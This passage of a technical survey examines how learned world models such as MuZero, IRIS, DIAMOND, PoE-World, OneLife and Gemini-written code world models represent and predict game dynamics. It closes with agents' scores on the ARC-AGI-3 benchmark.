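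Training the unrolled states to match the encoded ones does not guarantee that they will match over a long unrolling. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) measured this agreement in three newer systems, with 100% meaning a perfect match. One of them, TD-MPC2, learns from rewards and values without reconstructing images, as MuZero does. On CartPole, it scored 97.4% after ten steps when it received the true positions and velocities as input, but only 29.6% when it learned from images.

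Low agreement did not prevent high rewards. To find out why, the researchers removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy networks and planned with its dynamics model alone. Versions with accurate dynamics models did as well as before, but the image-based versions for CartPole and a swinging pendulum did much worse, because the removed networks had been compensating for poor dynamics models.

Part of the difficulty was that a single image does not show how fast anything is moving. When the researchers added the true velocities to TD-MPC2's input at the start, its agreement after ten steps rose from 29.6% to 80.8%. They tested only simple, predictable tasks, and none of the systems was MuZero. Still, the results show that a successful agent can have a forward model whose predictions soon stop matching the world.

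### Which plans the model evaluates correctly

Value equivalence requires correct values, so a hidden state that differs from the real one is not necessarily an error. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, therefore tested the values directly. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, in which the player lands a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They gave the learned models sequences of actions and compared the predicted total reward with the real one:

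error = | Σ γᵏrₜ₊ₖ − Σ γᵏr̂ₖ |

The first sum uses the real rewards, and the second uses the model's predictions.

When the actions came from MuZero's own policy, the errors were close to zero over a few steps but grew with longer sequences. They grew within the number of steps the agents unrolled during training, which was ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced their training data.

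The researchers then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. The error was larger for sequences MuZero was less likely to choose. Models saved early in training also mispredicted the value of the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits planning, because a search can't identify a better strategy if the model gives it the wrong value. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because policies earn similar rewards over only five steps.

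To test how much the model could contribute to a search, He and colleagues replaced the value network with random play inside the model. They ran some searches guided by MuZero's policy and others that treated all moves as equally promising. The unguided search partly worked in Cart Pole, though much less well than a search with the real simulator, and failed completely in the other two games.

Search guided by the policy did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. Besides saving time, the policy kept the search in Cart Pole close to familiar actions, where the model's predictions were more accurate.

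This test is harder than normal play because it removes the value network, which MuZero normally uses to evaluate each new position immediately instead of simulating a long random continuation. Throughout training, the complete agents did substantially better with search than without it, although the value network may explain some of that advantage. He et al. suspect that the learned model helps mainly by giving MuZero a more powerful way to calculate its policy and values, and much less by helping it discover new strategies through planning.

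The search can also help during training even if it adds little afterwards. Hamrick and others, cited by He and colleagues, found that planning improved the policy mainly by producing more informative games and better training targets. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's search-based training with Q-learning, which uses no search, the agent learned Ms. Pacman more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

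If AlphaZero's search tries an unusual move, the rules still give the correct next position. MuZero's learned model is least reliable for positions its policy rarely reaches, so its search may continue from a wrong position.

### Turning hidden states back into boards

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a *decoder*, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen. They trained one MuZero with a decoder and one without in each of five games: Go on a 9×9 board, Gomoku (where players try to get five stones in a row), and three Atari games. The board-game scores below are ratings, with the version without a decoder set at 1,000. The Atari scores are average points.

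| Game | Score with decoder | Score without decoder | Effect of very large searches |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 9×9 Go | 1,089 | 1,000 | Stronger play |
| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 | Stronger play |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 | Weaker play |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 | Weaker play |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 | No change |

The decoder had no consistent effect on playing strength. The differences may come from chance variation between training runs, since Go ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 across other decoder settings with no clear trend.

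In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate after a few unrolled steps, but some stones were blurry after 20. Even when the researchers unrolled a whole game from the first move, the decoded positions followed its general course. In the Atari games, the pictures followed the real screens for five steps but drifted away over longer unrollings. Small moving objects, such as the ball in Pong, were among the first to blur. Guei and colleagues suggest that the five-step limit in training may explain this.

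These results show that MuZero can keep a readable board without an obvious loss of strength, but they do not prove that an ordinary MuZero stores one. The decoder was trained together with the rest of the system, so training also pushed the hidden states to contain what the decoder needed. In the Atari games, the researchers also trained the unrolled states to match the encoded ones. A poor picture from the decoder does not prove that the hidden state lacks the information, either. The Breakout decoder failed to show the ball even with no unrolling, yet the agent played well, so the hidden state may have contained the ball's position in a form that the decoder did not recover.

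The researchers also used the decoder to view the positions inside a search. In one Gomoku search, legal positions were clear, but the boards became blurry when the search put a stone on an occupied point or continued after a player had won. In one imagined line, White completed five in a row after Black had already done so, but the value still predicted a win for Black. Across 500 games, values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game, as training on finished games was meant to ensure.

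Guei and colleagues also explain how a search can work with inaccurate values. The search chooses moves by their average value over many imagined positions, so errors in individual estimates can cancel. If the true value is 0.5 and four estimates are 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, their average is exactly 0.5. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 unrolled steps greatly reduced the error. In Pong, the estimates were consistently too high or too low, so the errors did not cancel, but they stayed within a narrow range.

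Averaging cannot remove errors that are always in the same direction, and larger searches rely more on predictions further ahead, which are less accurate. This may be why MuZero got worse at Breakout and Ms. Pacman when it ran thousands of simulations per move, but kept improving at Go and Gomoku. The researchers' mathematical argument that the search still finds the best move assumes that the average error shrinks towards zero.

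### Models that predict images

Other world models learn to predict the next image. This makes their predictions easier to inspect, and it pushes them to represent objects on the screen whether or not those objects affect the score. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two of these models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each image into 16 codes and predicts the next codes with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. DIAMOND starts with random noise and gradually turns it into the next image.

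Zhang trained linear probes on 10,000 frames from each game and scored them with R², which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always guesses the average. For the horizontal position of the ball in Breakout, the best probes scored 0.85 on IRIS and 0.81 on DIAMOND. The scores for its vertical position were lower, at 0.58 and 0.57. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, the scores for the ball were at least 0.95.

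The probes recovered the Breakout paddle's position and the score almost perfectly, but so did a linear probe on the raw pixels. Neither would count as part of a learned world model under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition. The ball's position is better evidence, since probes on the raw pixels did worse than guessing its average. Even so, probes on IRIS's image encoder alone reached 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer, which makes the predictions, added only 0.02.

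Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the directions that the probes had found. Stronger pushes changed the predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97, which Zhang takes as evidence that the model uses these representations. However, the test doesn't show that a specific change inside the model has the expected effect, because it measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether pushing the activations towards "ball further left" made IRIS predict a ball further left. Zhang also reports no comparison with pushes in random directions.

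A model that predicts images can also leave out an object that matters to the game. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considered using Breakout to compare DIAMOND with DreamerV3 and STORM. A detector found the ball in 86.4% of DIAMOND's predicted frames, 5.1% of STORM's and none of DreamerV3's, though it may have missed some balls, and the STORM model came from an interrupted training run. The ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to an error measured over the whole image, even though a player needs it.

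Yao and colleagues replaced Breakout with the platform game CoinRun, and added the survival game Crafter and a version of Cartpole. They tested whether correcting a model's internal state once would improve its later predictions. Each model first made four predictions on its own. The researchers then replaced some of its activations with those it would have computed from the real image, and let it continue for eight more steps without further correction. For comparison, they ran an uncorrected copy with the same actions and random numbers.

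In one CoinRun example, the correction raised STORM's accuracy in predicting the terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, still above the uncorrected copy's 61.3%. On average, the correction improved later predictions in all nine combinations of model and game, though the benefit shrank over time in five. For DIAMOND on Cartpole, the benefit grew from 6.0 percentage points at the moment of correction to an average of 9.0 over the next eight steps.

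This method needs the activations from the real image, which are not available when a model is predicting the future. The researchers therefore tested ten methods that estimate the correction from training examples. Most had small or inconsistent effects. Of the 90 combinations of method, model and game, 68 did worse on new test cases than on the cases used to tune them, and 25 helped on the tuning cases but did harm on the new ones. An internal edit that works on the examples used to tune it may therefore fail on new ones.

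The researchers also looked for the part of each model that carried a correction forward. They restored one part at a time to its uncorrected state and measured how much of the benefit disappeared. In DIAMOND, the correction was carried mainly by the newest generated image. In DreamerV3, it was carried by the model's memory of earlier steps, so inspecting only the representation of the current frame would miss most of the lasting effect. In STORM, both the memory and the representation of the current frame carried it.

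Finally, Yao and colleagues trained one of the editing methods to improve the next four predictions instead of the current one. The new version outperformed the old one in only three of the nine combinations at the moment of correction, but in six by steps 17 to 24.

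## Combining many small probabilistic rules into one world model

MuZero and the image-predicting models store what they learn about a game in neural network weights. Another approach is to learn hundreds of small rules, each a few lines of code, and combine their predictions by multiplying probabilities. Each rule, or *expert*, gives a probability distribution over one part of the next state, such as the player's vertical speed. Together the experts form a forward model that a person can read.

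The two main systems of this kind, PoE-World and OneLife, do not learn by self-play. PoE-World learns from a short demonstration of a game, and OneLife from a single game that a language model explores. Both need only a record of states and actions, so self-play could in principle supply the data, but neither research team tested this.

### Why one large model is hard to learn

A neural network has to learn from examples that walls are solid, and it may need very many. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *PoE-World* that even after training on almost 100 hours of play, DIAMOND sometimes generated scenes of a player walking through a wall.

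A program needs less data because one line can state a rule that covers every situation, but the right program is hard to find. Suppose a game has 20 rules and a language model suggests three versions of each. There are then 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible programs containing all 20 rules, and a program with 19 correct rules would still fail whenever the last one mattered. If the system can test each rule separately against the data, it has only 60 candidates to check. In practice, several rules often affect the same object at the same moment, so the system must also combine their predictions and decide how much weight to give each.

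### Multiplying instead of averaging

A product of experts multiplies the probabilities that the experts give to each possible next state s′, after raising each to a weight θ:

p(s′) = p₁(s′)^θ₁ × p₂(s′)^θ₂ × … / Z

Z is the sum of these products over all possible next states, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. A weight of 0 removes an expert, and a higher weight gives it more influence.

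Suppose an object can move to one of three positions, and two experts disagree about which is most likely:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expert A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Expert B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Product, both weights 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Product, B's weight raised to 2 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Plain average | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

With equal weights, the products are 0.16, 0.02 and 0.06. Dividing each by their sum, 0.24, gives the third row. Raising B's weight to 2 squares its probabilities to 0.04, 0.04 and 0.36, which makes position 3 the most likely.

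Both experts give position 2 a low probability, and the product gives it a lower one than either, whereas an average always lies between the two. Hinton (1999), in *Products of Experts*, illustrates the product's advantage with sentences. One expert can check that the tenses agree and another that the subject agrees with the verb. A product gives a low probability to any sentence that breaks either rule, but an average still gives substantial probability to a sentence that satisfies only one.

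Multiplication also handles uninformative experts well. If B gave each position a probability of one third, the product would be exactly A's prediction. The average would be 0.57, 0.22 and 0.22, which is much vaguer. This matters in a model with hundreds of experts, because most of them are irrelevant to any particular prediction.

However, an expert that gives the true outcome a probability of zero makes the product for that outcome zero, whatever the other experts predict. Multiplication can also count the same evidence twice. Two copies of expert A, each with a weight of 1, give position 1 a probability of 0.97, although the second copy adds no information. Giving each copy a weight of 0.5 restores the original 0.80, so the right weight for one expert depends on which others are in the model.

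Statisticians were already combining forecasts by taking weighted averages of log probabilities, which amounts to the same formula. According to Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, they mostly looked for the best weights for existing models. He proposed training the experts together. He notes that a product can fit the data well even if each expert assigns a lot of probability to outcomes that never happen, as long as different experts do so for different outcomes. PoE-World is closer to the older practice, since a language model writes the experts first and the system then fits only their weights.

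One of Hinton's examples shows how a product of experts can generalise. He fitted 15 experts to clusters of points on a grid, with one cluster missing. The fitted model represented each cluster as the overlap of two experts stretched along different axes, and it also generated points at the missing position. In a game, this kind of generalisation lets a model predict what happens when familiar objects appear in a new arrangement. But if a combination is missing from the data because the rules forbid it, the product will wrongly predict it unless some expert excludes it.

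### How PoE-World learns a game

PoE-World learns from lists of the objects on an Atari game's screen, with their types, positions, sizes and velocities, rather than from pixels. A program called OCAtari produces these lists by reading the game's memory. The researchers supply a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, or less than a minute of play, that shows how things in the game behave but not how to win. In the platform game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player in the demonstration never scores a point.

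PoE-World then builds its model in five steps:

1. **Write the experts.** The language model GPT-4o reads a few frames as text, suggests reasons for each change and turns each reason into a short Python function. If a player who is touching both a ladder and an unidentified object starts to climb, one function attributes the climb to the ladder and another to the unidentified object.
2. **Turn the functions into distributions.** If a function sets a velocity to −4, the expert gives −4 a high probability and adds some noise so that no other value has a probability of zero. The expert is uniform over anything the function does not set, and over everything when the function's condition does not hold.
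3. **Fit the weights.** An optimiser looks for the weights that give the recorded frames the highest total log probability, with a penalty for large weights.
4. **Remove weak experts.** PoE-World deletes any expert whose weight is below 0.01.
5. **Repeat.** As the agent plays, it adds its new observations to the data and goes through the steps again.

The third step fits the weights by *maximum likelihood* estimation. In the example above, raising B's weight from 1 to 2 doubles the probability of position 3, so the optimiser would raise that weight if the object usually went there. This step can also determine whether the ladder or the unidentified object explains the climb, provided the data include frames in which the player touches only one of them.

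Some experts predict several frames ahead. One predicts that if the player jumps to the right from a platform, the vertical velocity will be −6, −7, −4, 0, 2, 6 and 9 over the next seven frames, where negative numbers mean upwards. Experts can also use the whole history of the game, so the model can account for facts that the current frame does not show, such as how long the player has been falling. A shared hidden state could store these facts instead, but adding a new quantity to it could mean rewriting every expert.

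Computing the sum Z over all possible next states could be impractical. A game with 50 object features, each with 20 possible values, would have 20⁵⁰ possible next states. PoE-World treats the features as independent given the history and rescales the probabilities for each feature separately, which would take only 50 sums of 20 terms. As a result, the experts cannot represent links between features. Suppose a monster always moves one square, either right or up, with equal probability. A model that treats the two directions as independent can give each the correct probability and still predict that the monster will stay still a quarter of the time and move diagonally a quarter of the time.

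*Hard constraints* remove some of these impossible states. Landing on a platform is difficult to model exactly, so PoE-World's experts predict a general downward path that could leave the player's feet slightly inside the platform. The language model therefore also writes conditions that the next state should meet, and the full formula becomes:

p(next state) ∝ (product of experts) × [1 if at least one constraint holds, otherwise 0]

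PoE-World kept four constraints for *Montezuma's Revenge*. They require the player's feet to be level with the top of a platform or conveyor belt, or the player's body to be centred on a ladder or rope. The next state has to satisfy only one of them because the game's physics is odd. For instance, a player climbing down a ladder can overlap the platform at the top of the ladder.

### PoE-World's results

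Piriyakulkij and colleagues combined the learned model with a planner and tested it on Pong and *Montezuma's Revenge*. They also built an altered version of each game, for which PoE-World received no demonstration. The altered Pong has three balls and three opponents. The altered *Montezuma's Revenge* stacks three copies of part of the first room, with more ladders and more skulls to jump over.

They compared it with three other methods. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that trains a policy without a forward model. ReAct prompts a language model to reason in writing before it chooses actions. WorldCoder uses a language model to write the whole world model as one program. A *Pong* score is the player's points minus the opponent's in a game to 21. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player gets 100 points for reaching a key.

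| Method | Pong | Altered Pong | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Altered *Montezuma's Revenge* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReAct | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World still loses at Pong by about 12 points, but it needs little experience. It had at most 3,000 steps of play beyond the demonstration, while PPO took more than a million steps to overtake it. Training PPO inside the learned model first also reduced the number of steps it needed in the real game to beat random play, from a million to about 200,000.

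In *Montezuma's Revenge*, reaching the key takes at least 100 actions, and PPO gets no reward before then. PoE-World's planner starts with the goal of touching the key. It uses the world model to work out which objects the player can reach from which others, finds the shortest route to the key, and removes any link between objects that fails in the real game. PPO had neither this planner nor a demonstration, so its score of 0 is weak evidence about the value of combining experts.

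WorldCoder is a better comparison because it had the same planner and demonstrations as PoE-World. Its program for *Montezuma's Revenge* had fewer than 100 lines and let the player fly freely around the room. PoE-World's program had more than 4,000 lines and represented how platforms and ladders limit the player's movement.

The scores of 100 also depend on repeated attempts. The planner makes some random choices, so the researchers ran it three times on each world model. Five of nine attempts succeeded in the original game and four of nine in the altered one. Without the hard constraints, two of nine succeeded in each game, although accuracy in predicting the next frame barely changed. The researchers suggest that the constraints make bad predictions just good enough to plan with. Nine attempts per game are too few to measure how much the constraints help.

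On 1,000 frames from random play in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the model predicted 76% of the moving objects' attributes correctly, compared with 58% for WorldCoder. It got the whole next observation right only 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. Small errors add up quickly, since four independent predictions that are each 76% reliable are all correct only 33% of the time. In Pong, all the methods did about equally well on random frames because a random player rarely hits the ball, so these frames barely test the rules for hitting it.

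The object detector also limits what these results show. OCAtari missed some objects and misplaced others, and these errors matter because many experts depend on whether two objects are touching. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to correct the detector by hand for each game, which they say made it infeasible to test all the Atari games. PoE-World also received the types and boundaries of the objects and a ready-made function for detecting contact, so it did not learn everything from a minute of play.

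### OneLife: rules with preconditions

PoE-World's experts mostly describe how objects move. In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to Crafter, a survival game in which the player also gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies that move partly at random. They rebuilt the game as Crafter-OO, which provides its complete state as structured text, including the map, the player's inventory and every creature.

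OneLife learns from a single game, which ends if the player dies. A language model explores without rewards. Its instructions cover general features of survival games, such as hostile creatures and tools that need materials, but not Crafter's specific rules. It survived for about 400 steps on average, compared with 100 for random play. It often failed to work out how to make advanced tools, and it tended to forget what it had learned earlier.

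For each change in the recorded states, a language model writes one or more *laws*. A law has a precondition, which determines when it applies, and an effect, which predicts a small part of the next state. For example, one law applies when the player tries to mine a stone block and has a pickaxe, and it predicts that the inventory gains one stone and grass replaces the block. The language model can also propose laws for events that the recording doesn't show, such as recipes for other tools, so a correct law may come from the model's general knowledge instead of the recorded game.

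To predict one quantity, such as a zombie's horizontal position, OneLife multiplies the distributions from the laws that are currently active and predict that quantity:

p(value) ∝ product over active laws i of φᵢ(value)^θᵢ

Here φᵢ is law i's distribution and θᵢ is its weight. Fitting follows the same restriction, so if the player moves right while a zombie moves left, that step affects the weights of the player movement and zombie movement laws but not the inventory laws. Like PoE-World, OneLife treats the quantities as independent given the current state and action.

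Khan and colleagues tested the model by having it rank the true next state against altered versions that broke the game's rules, such as by letting a player make a tool without the materials. Each test had 7 to 11 candidates. The mean reciprocal rank below is the average of 1 divided by the true state's rank, so a model that always ranked it second would score 0.5. The last column gives the number of changes needed to turn the model's own prediction into the true state.

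| Model | True state ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank | Changes needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 | 8.8 |
| OneLife's laws without fitted weights | 13.0% | 0.429 | 8.5 |
| OneLife's laws with PoE-World's fitting | 10.8% | 0.351 | 10.6 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.264 | 27.2 |
| Random model | 8.5% | 0.322 | 121.5 |

OneLife did best at ranking, but it still put the true state first less than one time in five. Fitting the weights improved its rankings but not the accuracy of its own predictions. WorldCoder assumes that a game has no randomness, which is a serious handicap here.

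The comparison with PoE-World covers only the fitting method, because PoE-World's way of writing experts is specific to Atari. OneLife had the higher mean reciprocal rank in 16 of 23 scenarios. PoE-World's fitting did worse than no fitting. Khan and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant experts, which add uniform predictions about things they do not model. That explanation seems incomplete, since an exactly uniform prediction cancels out of a product.

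The researchers also checked whether the model could choose the better of two plans, and it did so in all three tests:

- **Mining stone:** making a pickaxe first yielded three stones and mining immediately yielded none, both in the model and in the real game.
- **Making swords:** using one crafting table for every sword produced four swords, and placing a new table for each produced two. The model again matched the real game exactly.
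- **Fighting zombies:** making a sword first doubled the damage per second in the real game, from 1.0 to 2.0. The model predicted 1.67 and 2.03, so it chose the right plan but greatly underestimated the benefit.

Some of these plans took more than 30 steps, so the model stayed useful over long predictions. But the researchers wrote both plans in each test, and choosing between two plans is much easier than finding a good one. Random guessing would get all three tests right one time in eight.

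### How readable the combined model is

A person can read one expert in a minute and may spot a mistake without running anything. For example, OneLife's law for making a stone pickaxe requires one piece of wood and one stone, but it doesn't check for a crafting table, which the real game also requires. Its law for recovering health uses a maximum of 20, about twice the real limit.

A model can contain an incorrect law without making the same mistake itself, because that law's weight may be close to zero or other laws may outweigh it. For example, two of OneLife's laws for skeletons conflict. One predicts that a skeleton stays where it is, while the other gives equal probabilities to staying, moving one square left and moving one square right, and does the same for vertical movement.

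Suppose the first law, with some noise, gives staying a probability of 0.9 and each horizontal move 0.05. The second law is uniform over these three options, so it cancels out and the result depends on the first law's weight. The skeleton stays in its column 90% of the time at a weight of 1, 68% at 0.5, and 33% at 0, even though the text of both laws is the same in all three cases.

The weights are at least easy to trace for a single prediction. The ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes is the product of the experts' ratios, each raised to the power of that expert's weight. In the earlier example, A makes position 1 eight times as likely as position 3, and B makes it one third as likely. With both weights at 1, the combined ratio is 8/3, or about 2.7. With B's weight at 2, it is 8/9. A reader who disagrees with a prediction can therefore list the active experts and see exactly how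 much each contributed, which the weights of a neural network do not allow.

The model as a whole is much harder to understand. PoE-World's model for *Montezuma's Revenge* contains more than 4,000 lines, and a general fact such as "the player cannot walk through walls" need not appear in any single line. That behaviour may come from many experts, each covering one action or one type of object. If a reader deletes a faulty expert, the others may need refitting, because the optimiser chose their weights with the faulty one present.

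WorldCoder's program for the same game is far shorter and easier to read, but it wrongly lets the player fly. More recent work also uses programs that predict a single next state instead of a weighted combination. *OPINE-World* (2026), which learns the unfamiliar puzzle games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, collects the cases its transition program predicts wrongly and uses them to write a corrected version.

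## Writing the learned rules as code or text

PoE-World and OneLife build a world model from hundreds of small rules. A language model can also write the rules as a single program, with functions for the legal moves, the next position, the reward and the end of the game. A planner can then use this *code world model* to search ahead, much as AlphaZero uses the rules its programmers supplied. Some systems instead keep the rules as written notes, which a language model consults as it plays.

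The task is much easier if the system also receives the rules in writing. The language model then has to translate them correctly, and recorded play mainly helps catch mistakes. Without written rules, the system has to work out from play what each action does, and often what counts as winning.

### From recorded moves to a program

This short program is a complete world model of tic-tac-toe:

```python
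LINES = [(0,1,2), (3,4,5), (6,7,8), (0,3,6),
         (1,4,7), (2,5,8), (0,4,8), (2,4,6)]

def winner(board):            # 1 = crosses, -1 = noughts, 0 = nobody
    for a, b, c in LINES:
        if board[a] != 0 and board[a] == board[b] == board[c]:
            return board[a]
    return 0

def is_over(board):
    return winner(board) != 0 or 0 not in board

def legal_moves(board):
    return [] if is_over(board) else [i for i in range(9) if board[i] == 0]

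def apply_move(board, player, i):
    new = board.copy()
    new[i] = player
    return new, -player

def reward(board, player):
    return winner(board) * player
```

A planner calls `legal_moves` to list the options, `apply_move` to get the position after each one, `is_over` to check whether the game has ended, and `reward` to score the line of play.

Recorded games serve as tests for the program. Suppose crosses win a recorded game by completing the top row while two squares are still empty. The record lists no legal moves after that, but a first draft of the program might count every empty square as a legal move and return those two. The language model can use this mismatch to identify which function to fix.

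WorldCoder, which Tang, Key and Ellis introduced in 2024, builds such a program while its agent acts in the environment. When the program predicts a transition wrongly, the language model receives the failed case and writes a new version. A correction can introduce other errors, so WorldCoder keeps the versions in a tree and chooses which one to work on next by *Thompson sampling*, drawing a random score for each version and picking the highest. Scores tend to be higher for versions that fit more of the data and for versions that the language model has rarely tried to fix.

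WorldCoder also requires the program to be optimistic, meaning it must predict that some sequence of actions reaches the goal. The agent tries that sequence, and if the prediction is wrong, the failure gives it new data. Without this requirement, a program could fit all the data while predicting that nothing happens in untried situations, and the agent would have no reason to try them.

### Adding opponents, dice and hidden cards

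At Google DeepMind, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, extended this approach to two-player games, including games with dice and hidden cards. Their agent learns a game in five steps:

1. It plays five complete games with random moves and records the positions, observations, rewards and legal moves.
2. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro reads these records and the written rules, and writes the program. Dice rolls and card deals enter the program as the moves of an extra player called "chance".
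3. A script turns every recorded transition into unit tests, which check the predicted state, observations, rewards and legal moves.
4. Gemini repairs the program until it passes every test or reaches a limit of 500 attempts.
5. In real games, the agent runs 1,000 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search inside the program before each move.

Lehrach and colleagues compared two methods of repair. One adds each new error message to a single long chat with Gemini. The other searches a tree of program versions, as WorldCoder does, and starts a fresh prompt for each repair. In the five games without hidden information, both methods produced programs that passed every test, after an average of 2 to 17 calls to Gemini. The researchers used the tree search for the harder games because it can return to an earlier version when a repair goes wrong.

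Because the agent has no trained value network, the search judges a new position by playing it out ten times with random moves or by calling a value function that Gemini has written. The recorded games contain no correct values to test such a function against, so Gemini writes several and the agent picks one by running a tournament inside the learned program. Value functions improved play in only two of the ten games.

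Card games pose another problem, because the search has no single known position to start from. If the deck contains only a jack, a queen and a king, and the player holds the king, the opponent must have the jack or the queen. The search picks one of these, simulates the game from there, and repeats this with new picks. It pools the results because the player must choose a move without knowing which card the opponent has.

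An *inference function*, also written by Gemini, makes the guesses. It takes what one player has seen and done and returns a full history that could have led there, including the deal and the opponent's moves. A test replays this history in the program and checks that the player would have seen the same things. Passing the test shows that the history is possible, but not how likely it is. A function that always guessed that the opponent held the queen would pass as long as the card stayed hidden, even though the jack is equally likely.

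In the main experiments, the recorded games showed all the hidden cards. Lehrach and colleagues also tried a "closed deck" version in which the records contained only what one player could see. Tests then cannot check the hidden part of the state directly, so they check only whether the inferred history reproduces the player's observations and whether random games finish without errors.

### Results on ten games

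The main opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves, given the same written rules and recorded games. Lehrach and colleagues invented four of the ten games so that Gemini could not have seen them in training. The accuracy column below is the share of tests the program passed on transitions from new games. The results are for the agent with the learned program.

| Game | Accuracy | Result over 200 games | Games Gemini forfeited |
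|---|---:|---|---:|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 5 wins, 195 draws | 0 |
| Connect four | 100% | 200 wins | 3 |
| Backgammon | 99.9% | 200 wins | 200 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe (new) | 100% | 182 wins, 17 losses, 1 draw | 0 |
| Generalised chess (new) | 100% | 200 wins | 189 |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | Average gain of 0.8 | 0 |
| Bargaining | 98.3% | Average score of 8.9 to 4.0 | 1 |
| Gin rummy | 75–79% | Average gain of 122 | 199 |
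| Quadranto (new) | 100% | 166 wins, 26 losses, 8 draws | 16 |
| Hand of war (new) | 98.1% | 68 wins, 118 losses, 14 draws | 16 |

The agent matched or beat Gemini in nine games, but many of its wins were forfeits. The players did not receive a list of legal moves, and an illegal move lost the game. Having a program that lists the legal moves correctly is an advantage, but the backgammon and chess results are weak evidence of better strategy. Connect four and generalised tic-tac-toe are better evidence that search inside a learned program can beat a language model's direct choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and newer models may choose moves much better.

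The agent's wins in gin rummy were misleading. The game's scoring has several stages, and Gemini never produced a program that passed all the tests. The agent still won almost every game against Gemini because Gemini forfeited, but it lost slightly on average to an opponent that played random legal moves. In Hand of war, it also lost more games than it won against the random player.

Lehrach and colleagues also played search using the learned programs against the same search using the real rules, and they describe the two as similarly good in the games without hidden information. Their backgammon results fit this description less well, since the learned program won only 15 of 200 games although it was 99.9% accurate.

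With a closed deck, the inference functions became less accurate, but the agent's record against Gemini in Hand of war improved to 95 wins and 67 losses. The researchers suggest that Gemini could invent a simpler hidden state when it did not have to match the recorded one.

A learned program can also be used to train policies that choose moves without search, which is faster. Lehrach and colleagues trained such policies for 10 million steps with PPO, the reinforcement learning method that PoE-World was also compared against. In the games without hidden information, these policies usually lost to the agent that searched.

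Every agent received the written rules, even for the four invented games. The experiment therefore tests how well a language model translates and debugs rules, but doesn't show whether five random games would be enough to discover them. The written rules also cover situations that random play rarely reaches, such as an advanced chess endgame, even if no recorded game includes them.

### Games with no instructions

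In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, agents play games without being given the rules (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). An agent sees a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It has to work out what these actions do and what the goal is. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones, so an agent that misunderstands a rule on an easy level can get stuck later.

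The score rewards learning from few actions. Ten people tried each game, and the human baseline h for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. If the agent completes the level in a actions, it scores:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level scores 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Reasoning and running code do not lower the score. The game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. For example, an agent that completes the first four of six levels at the human baseline scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 21, or 48%. If it takes twice as many actions on the fourth level, it scores 33%.

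There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and 55 private games for a competition. The public games are easier, and the Foundation does not accept scores on them as a measure of progress.

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. Part of the difficulty was visual. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated the logic of five public games using short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of these text versions without receiving the rules, although it had scored 0.4% on the semi-private games. The text versions were not exact copies, because some of the original puzzles depend on spatial layout.

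Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize reports results for two *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to the game. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. With this harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 held the highest listed score, 81.2%, on 22 November (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026, *Tycho*). The provider adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. With it, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

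The winning score was lower in the competition on the private games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%. All the winning entries were open source and could run offline.

### Does the agent need a program?

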